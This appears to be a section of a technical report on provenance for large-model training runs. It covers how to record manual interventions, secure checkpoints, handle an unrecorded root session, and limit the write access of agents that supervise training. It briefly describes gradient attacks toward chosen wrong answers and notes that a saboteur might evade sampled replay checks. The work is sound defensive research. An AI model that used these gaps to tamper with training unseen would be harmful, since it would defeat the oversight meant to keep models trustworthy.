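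A small change can still do harm, because an attacker can choose its direction. Su and colleagues tested their system against an attacker who knew its tolerance and pushed the gradients as far as that tolerance allowed towards chosen wrong answers. The attack never succeeded against their system, though it got past the older methods. This is encouraging for fine-tuning, but nobody has shown that it holds for the much longer pretraining of a large model, where an attacker could repeat a small push over many more steps.

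## Recording manual changes as inputs to the run

Letting engineers change a run on purpose, and making every change part of the run's record, is more practical than forbidding changes after launch. A ban would keep provenance simple, but it would also rule out repairs that have saved large models.

### How often teams change a run

Meta's OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, is a well-documented early case. Training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 calendar days, according to the reference page *OPT-175B*. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones.

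The engineers also made deliberate changes, which *OPT* lists. They lowered the learning rate, reduced the gradient-clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3, and moved to a newer version of Megatron. They replaced AdamW with SGD, then switched back when progress stalled. Meta published a 114-page logbook of this work. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* point out that the logbook gives the intent behind each experiment, which the loss curves can't show.

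Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, had roughly 20 loss spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that triggered it. A list of PaLM's training files would therefore include data the final model was never trained on.

Some teams have since automated this. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes code that skips an update when the loss spikes and returns the data to later batches at random. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping only postponed the spikes, so it may not cure the problem. But an automatic rule still makes provenance easier to track than manual decisions do, because the lab can declare the rule at launch and log each use.

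Recent training runs still need people to intervene. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a 375-billion-parameter model whose pretraining took 450,000 steps in two phases. Between the phases, the team changed the data mix and discarded the optimizer state. The team also rolled the run back 40 times to a checkpoint older than the latest one, once losing 4,217 steps. At one problematic point in training, the job resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times.

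The K2 team separates automatic restarts from "interventions", meaning deliberate human changes to the configuration, data or code. This distinction is useful for provenance because nobody could review every restart. A restart with the same inputs needs only an automatic log entry, while an intervention needs a review and a new record.

Marin 32B, a model from an open research project, shows how many interventions one training run can contain. The Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that on most days a single person kept the run going. Marin's own retrospective lists the training steps at which the changes occurred.

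| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| 18,500 and 21,010 | Different hardware and a different batch size |
| 56,400 | Tighter gradient clipping |
| 72,200 | A second clipping rule, which the team accidentally turned off from about 74,000 to 80,000 |
| 80,000 | A new model architecture, starting from the old weights |
| 160,000 | A falling learning rate, a new data mix and a new shuffling method |
| 174,000 | An extra dataset of Python code |

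The team also discarded several attempts, including one that had trained on questions from GSM8K, a standard mathematics test. The team had updated its data-preparation code to leave those questions out, but the cluster had already cached the older version of the dataset. Someone reading a record that listed only the updated code would have wrongly concluded that the training data excluded those questions.

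### Stopping, changing and starting again

Provenance stays accurate if each manual change goes through the platform as a new launch:

1. The job finishes its current step, saves a checkpoint and stops.
2. The control plane hashes the checkpoint, confirms that it loads, and copies it to storage that nobody on the training nodes can alter.
3. An engineer submits the change as a commit or a new configuration file, and a second person reviews it.
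4. The platform starts a fresh environment, checks the checkpoint's hash again and loads it.
5. When this part of the run ends, the platform signs a new record that includes the changed settings and names the earlier checkpoint as an input.

A planned stop loses little training if it comes shortly after a checkpoint. On the Solar Open cluster, Lablup found that operators who stopped a job then lost three to six minutes of work, while unexpected failures later in the interval between checkpoints lost two to three hours. Restarting the job takes additional time.

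The loading test in the second step matters because saving can fail. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model whose checkpoint at training step 3,009 was unreadable, so the next stage had to start from step 2,909.

The model's history becomes a chain of segments. If C₀ is the model's initial state and Pᵢ stands for the code, settings and data of segment i, then

Cᵢ = Train(Cᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ).

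Each segment is one build, and a verifier can follow the records back from the final model to the launch.

The platform can record the earlier checkpoint's hash in `resolvedDependencies`, the field for dependencies in SLSA's provenance format. Because that list may be incomplete, the lab should also name the checkpoint in the external parameters.

A manual change that produces a new checkpoint without training needs its own record that lists every checkpoint it used. For example, Marin's team once rebuilt the optimizer state outside the training job, and the K2 team began a later stage of training from the average of four checkpoints.

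The lab should also keep the records of discarded attempts. Without them, someone could restart a segment until the model behaved in a particular way, and the remaining records would look complete and show no sign of the selection.

Hardware changes also belong in the record. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a move to another cluster that halved the number of data-parallel ranks. One training loss shifted because the program divided the same batch differently. Donaghy and colleagues avoided one such effect by making the data order independent of the number of machines.

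The records need to be stored safely. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) stores a record for each stage, from training to evaluation, both beside that stage's output and in a central registry. Anyone who receives the weights can then find their history even if the registry is unavailable.

### Changing a setting without stopping

Stopping a large job just to lower one setting can seem excessive. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) describes a control server that accepts commands, such as a new learning rate, while the job runs. The training program applies each command after a step, and the server logs it so that someone can replay the changes later.

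*AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that supervise reinforcement learning. The agents can change a running job only through a designated control file, and a check rejects any live change that modifies other files. To edit the training code or the data loader, they must stop the job and resume from a checkpoint. The system records each change and the step at which it took effect, and confirms that the program is using the new value. In one run, the agents started with 131 proposals and put 20 plans into effect, which is too many to rely on someone remembering to record each one.

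A channel like this keeps provenance complete only if the control plane operates it and copies every command into the signed record, and nobody can bypass it through a shell. A live change also leaves the old processes running, with any earlier tampering still in their memory. Live changes are therefore better suited to a few numerical settings than to new code.

### A 60-day run with one unrecorded session

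Suppose a lab trains a model for 60 days on about as many GPUs as OPT-175B used (992). The lab declares three changes and follows the full procedure each time, which divides the run into four segments.

| Segment | Days | Starting point | Declared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–12 | New weights | None |
| 2 | 13–27 | Checkpoint from day 12 | Lower learning rate |
| 3 | 28–45 | Checkpoint from day 27 | New data mix |
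| 4 | 46–60 | Checkpoint from day 45 | New version of the training library |

The platform last secured a checkpoint at the end of day 30. On day 31, somebody opens a root shell on a node, and nothing records what they do.

The record is still reliable for segments 1 and 2 and for the first three days of segment 3. Everything after the day-30 checkpoint is in doubt. That includes segment 4, even if nobody interfered with it, because it started from weights that the session may have changed.

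The day-30 checkpoint counts only because the platform had already secured it. Someone with root access might have been able to alter a checkpoint that existed only on the cluster's shared storage. The K2 team uses a scheduled job to copy finished checkpoints to Amazon's storage service. With a system like that, a checkpoint not yet copied on day 31 wouldn't count unless the platform had stored its hash where root couldn't change it and the file still matched.

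The verifier has to check every record in the chain, because SLSA rates each artifact independently of its dependencies. Segment 4 could meet Level 3 despite its doubtful starting checkpoint, so a verifier who looked only at the last record could miss the problem.

The lab can't reconstruct a missing record afterwards from its other records. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that developers can in principle regenerate an ordinary program's build log by rebuilding the program, but that the randomness in training makes the original record the only authoritative account.

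### Repeating, replaying or claiming less

According to the course notes, the OPT-175B logbook put the cost of idle nodes at $2,500 an hour, or $60,000 a day. Prices have since changed, but the figure is enough for a rough comparison of the lab's options.

| Option | Computing cost | Claim the lab could then make |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat days 31 to 60 | $1.8 million | Complete provenance for a new final model |
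| Replay days 31 to 45 exactly | $900,000 | Complete provenance for the existing model, if the weights match and segment 4 began in a clean environment |
| Replay day 31 and a random tenth of the later days | $234,000 | A long-lasting change is unlikely |
| Publish a weaker claim | Almost nothing | Complete provenance up to day 30 only |

To repeat the 30 days, the lab would reinstall the nodes, start from the day-30 checkpoint and apply the third declared change again after day 45. The new chain would have five segments, because the day-30 checkpoint now ends one of them. This would delay the release by about a month. The new model might differ slightly from the old one, so the lab would have to repeat its evaluations.

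The fresh environment on day 46 makes the second option possible. If an exact replay reproduces the day-45 checkpoint, including the optimizer state and data position, then segment 4 had a sound starting point, and its own record covers what happened after that. This works only if the platform removed everything that root could have left behind. If the lab has kept intermediate checkpoints, it can replay several intervals at once on different machines, which would take less time than a rerun.

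Replaying a sample takes much less compute but can't rule out tampering across the whole period, since it could easily miss a file edited on day 31 that affected one hour of training on day 40.

Any replay depends on which checkpoints still exist. The K2 team saves one about every 250 steps but later deletes most of them, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. Nguyen and colleagues limit storage to one epoch's checkpoints. They commit to the hashes of those checkpoints, then keep only the parts chosen for checking. Su and colleagues point out that longer intervals between checkpoints require less stored evidence but make it harder to locate a discrepancy precisely. A lab that discovers an unrecorded session should therefore stop deleting checkpoints immediately.

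With the weaker claim, the lab would disclose the root session, give its date and say its effects are unknown. This is honest and probably good enough for a research model. For a model that many people will rely on, exact replay looks like the best choice if the lab has prepared for it. Otherwise the lab has to choose between a month's delay and a sampled check that a careful saboteur might pass.

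### Faults that appear only in a live process

Engineers may object that stopping a job destroys the evidence they need. The cause of a hang may exist only in the memory of the stuck processes, and a fault may not return after a restart. In the K2 run, six attempts reached a particular step, and only five had a loss spike there.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify putting the debugged processes back into the run. When a job hangs, the platform can remove the stuck processes' access to the run's files and credentials, give them to the engineers, and restart the job on other nodes from the last secured checkpoint. The engineers can then use any debugger they like, because nothing from those processes will enter the model. Without spare nodes, the run has to wait, which would cost $2,500 an hour on the example cluster.

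A job that is still training but behaving strangely is harder to handle. The platform can secure a checkpoint, let the engineers examine the live job, and then resume from that checkpoint in a fresh environment. The lab loses the training done during the session, plus the time for a restart. For a session of an hour or two, this is a much smaller loss than having to repeat weeks of training because of a gap in the record.

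### When access to read counts as a change

The lab can keep the training done during a session if the engineer had read-only access. An ordinary debugger doesn't limit the engineer to reading, because on Linux, permission to read a process's memory also allows writing to it.

An engineer who reports only looking at a variable is probably telling the truth, but a verifier can't confirm this from the engineer's word or from the absence of a logged write. The lab should therefore treat the debugger as having written unless a control prevented it from writing.

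The engineer must not be able to alter or disable that control. The fixed profiling service described earlier would qualify, but a read-only mode that the engineer can switch off would not.

SLSA recommends explicit attestations rather than inferring security properties from a platform's configuration. Under this approach, for each reading session, the platform would sign a statement naming the user, the process and the control in force. Without that statement, a verifier would have to assume that the control was working during the session.

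This rule will count many harmless sessions as changes. The lab can still clear a session later by exactly replaying the interval that contains it, provided a fresh environment follows.

The same separation makes sense for AI agents. In the system that Tang and colleagues describe, four agents monitor training, three propose changes, and one reviews and applies them. A monitoring agent can still change the job if its account has write access, whatever its assigned role. The platform should let monitoring agents read only exported measurements and logs, and reserve write permission for the agent that applies changes through the recorded channel.
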